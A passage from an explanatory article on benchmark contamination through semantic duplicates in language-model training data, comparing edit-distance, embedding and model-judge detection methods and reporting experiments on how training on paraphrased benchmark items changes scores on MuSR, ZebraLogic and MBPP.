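Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination methods on the pairs they had confirmed. The best single method, GPT-4's search for 50-character substrings, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. GPT-3's 13-gram rule removed 6.1% and 0.1%. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the corpus with an n-gram method, so these percentages apply only to the duplicates that survived that filtering, not to all copies.

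The researchers tested embedding similarity and lexical scores on duplicates they had generated themselves. In most cases, embedding similarity separated those duplicates from other pairs better than the lexical scores did. The researchers did not test edit distance; the closest score they tested was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence.

A language model also sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by kind. The last column of the table contains predictions based on how edit distance works, because nobody has measured edit distance on these pairs.

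| Kind of semantic duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP | Within reach of edit distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% | Often |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% | Only if light |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% | Rarely |
| Another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% | No |
| Complementary task | 1.6% | 4.1% | Sometimes |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% | Rarely |
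| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2% | 42.9% | No |

A threshold that caught every pair in the first two rows and nothing else would find 25% of the CodeForces duplicates and 22% of the MBPP ones. The real share would be much lower, because many paraphrases change more than one word in five. A threshold can miss even a close restatement. In one CodeForces pair that the judge labelled exact, the corpus version moves the input format ahead of the rules of the game and rewrites the rules as a list.

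Complementary instructions can describe the same task. For example, "Remove the odd numbers from a list" and "Keep the even numbers from a list" need the same program and differ in two of their seven words. Their similar wording is a coincidence, since "Remove the even numbers from a list" differs from the first instruction by only one word but needs a different program.

### Training on semantic duplicates

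Spiesberger and colleagues investigated whether these duplicates matter by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in each of three benchmarks, then testing it on the original items from both halves. For MuSR, they used murder mysteries that the benchmark's creators had generated from trees of facts, and made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote alternative Python solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked reasoning for the training examples.

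The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on the half of the benchmark whose duplicates were in the training data, then on the held-out half. A single figure is for the held-out half or the whole benchmark.

| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 and 87.3 | 48.4 and 43.4 | 63.0 and 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | about 86 and 87 | 28 to 39 and 28 to 37 | 55.1 and 53.6 |
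| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65 to 69 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy as much as training on exact copies, and the gain was equally large on items whose duplicates the model had never seen. Memorised answers would have helped only on the half whose duplicates it had seen, so the model must have learned something general about this type of mystery. Part of the gain may come from the reasoning that Claude supplied, since accuracy rose to about 82% instead of 86% with a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini.

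Results differed on the other benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the version with all three changes lowered accuracy by almost nine points. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training had already included about half the benchmark. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly on the half of the benchmark that was copied, while semantic duplicates helped about equally on both halves.

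A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the sampled MBPP matches in the top 0.1% were semantic duplicates, which suggests that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given item. Spiesberger and colleagues applied that rate to 125 MuSR items by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each item. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through the data, again first for items with duplicates and then for held-out items.

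| Model | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 and 51.0 | 69.4 and 62.4 | 75.5 and 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 and 59.0 | 73.6 and 68.9 | 99.2 and 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 and 63.3 | 77.6 and 74.7 | 100.0 and 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised the held-out scores by 10 to 11 points in all three models, but the result is less robust for Olmo 3. After five passes, the two Qwen models had improved significantly, while Olmo 3 showed no gain. Part of Olmo 3's later gap arose because the model trained on ordinary data got worse.

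The amount of duplication is realistic for a single item but high for a whole benchmark, since 5% of the training examples duplicated MuSR. The rate also comes from MBPP, a set of beginners' programming tasks, which are far more common in training data than murder mysteries. The experiment therefore shows what would happen to a benchmark with as many duplicates as MBPP, but the data searched contained no duplicates of MuSR itself.

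### Embedding search and its own threshold

Embedding search can find many of the copies that edit distance misses. The usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Two items can score high even if they differ in word order or language, as long as the embedding model has learned both languages.

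Filtering by cosine similarity also requires a threshold. Spiesberger and colleagues plotted the share of real duplicates against cosine similarity for 128,408 pairs. Under 1% of pairs below 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 therefore removes some non-duplicates and misses many duplicates. One filter they tested, a code-embedding model with a cut-off of 0.8, removed only 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates.

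The right cut-off also depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.8 suited MMLU's abstract algebra questions but missed rephrased sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions, because they all use the same few terms.

The usual remedy is the two-stage check described earlier, a loose cut-off followed by a language model as judge. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* gives the share of benchmark items that each stage flagged in several public training sets.

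| Benchmark and training set | Embeddings alone | Confirmed by a model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K in OpenOrca | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| GSM8K in Tülu 3 | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| HumanEval in Tülu 3 | 100% | 46.3% |
| MATH in Open-Platypus | 99.8% | 91.0% |

Open-Platypus is known to include MATH problems, and the two stages nearly agree there. In OpenOrca, almost all the flagged GSM8K items had merely matched other arithmetic problems. The confirmed shares may be somewhat too low because the developers say the model checked only a subset of the matches.

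The first stage also improves the judge's precision, which depends on the share of candidate pairs that are duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a small model to recognise MBPP duplicates. On a test set, it found 89% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs. At those error rates, about 99% of the pairs it flagged would be duplicates if 40% of the candidates were, but only about 5% would be if 4 in 10,000 were.

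The approximate search in *SoftMatcha 2* falls between edit distance and embeddings of whole texts. It aligns two texts word by word and gives each aligned pair of words a cosine similarity c. Without insertions or deletions, the score is

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − c) − 1)),

where β is 10,000 and the sum runs over all the aligned pairs. The score is close to the lowest c, so one badly matched word lowers it sharply. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" have word similarities of 0.63 and 0.85, and the score is 0.62. Each inserted or deleted word multiplies the score by a factor below 1, which is closer to 1 for words that carry little information. Synonyms therefore cost less than under edit distance, but the method still compares words in order, so moved sentences remain a problem. Its developers found it hard to choose a threshold that was neither too tight nor too loose. Their program instead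 lowers the threshold until it has found a set number of matches, which works well for a person browsing results but doesn't decide which matches are contamination.

Embeddings are weaker on typing errors, which edit distance handles well. In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) tested several methods on about 400,000 pairs of texts in 41 languages, each pair consisting of a text and an altered version. The embedding models designed to capture meaning coped well with changed words, sentences and paragraphs but did significantly worse on typing errors within words. Those models are several years old, and newer ones may be more robust. But a misspelt copy is only a few character edits from the original, so running both searches is safer than replacing one with the other.

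### Contamination or ordinary learning material

Researchers disagree about whether semantic duplicates are contamination. Yang and colleagues argue that rephrased items count as contamination because training on them inflates scores so much. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, also include fragments of solutions, discussions and any text close enough in meaning to point towards the right answer.

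Song and colleagues support this view with an indirect test on 100 multiple-choice questions. One copy of a model passes each question to a second copy, which answers it. In the noisy version, one or more copies delete parts of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material before passing it on. Many models scored higher with the noisy questions than with faithful ones. Song and colleagues suggest that the scattered fragments triggered recall of contaminated training data. A simpler possibility is that several different rewordings together gave the second copy a clearer account of the question than one attempt at a faithful version did.

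*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models improve, semantic duplicates, such as paraphrases, increasingly produce the same gradients (the adjustments a training example makes to a model's parameters). If so, removing exact copies but leaving paraphrases achieves less with each generation of models.

However, many semantic duplicates cover material that any programming student would study, such as calculating the volume of a sphere or sorting a dictionary. In 43% of the MBPP duplicates and 63% of the CodeForces ones, the corpus contains a different problem that needs the same algorithm. Removing all semantic duplicates could also delete up to 10% of the training data, based on 4 texts in 10,000 for each of MBPP's 257 test items. The true share must be lower because one text can duplicate several items.

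Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may reasonably aim to cover every common task in training, since a model that has practised everything people ask of it is useful even if it generalises poorly. They reply that a benchmark score then no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems, and that developers should say so. Leech notes in *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data* that unfamiliar problems are hard to find. At least 3 of the 15 questions in an AIME 2025 exam had close variants online when the human contestants sat it.

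Spiesberger and colleagues propose testing the model on a related benchmark as well, to see what it learned from the duplicates. If training on duplicates raises the score on only one benchmark, the model has learned that benchmark's style of question, but if it raises both scores, the model has learned something more general. By this test, the semantic duplicates of MBPP items look like ordinary learning material. They raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, a gain of a little over twice its standard error, while exact copies of MBPP items did not raise it.

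The MuSR duplicates look more like contamination, since accuracy on a second set of detective stories stayed at about 28%. But guessing gives about 24% on those stories, so they may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. The case for calling a semantic duplicate contamination is therefore stronger when it repeats an item's particular facts and answer than when it shares only a standard method with the item.
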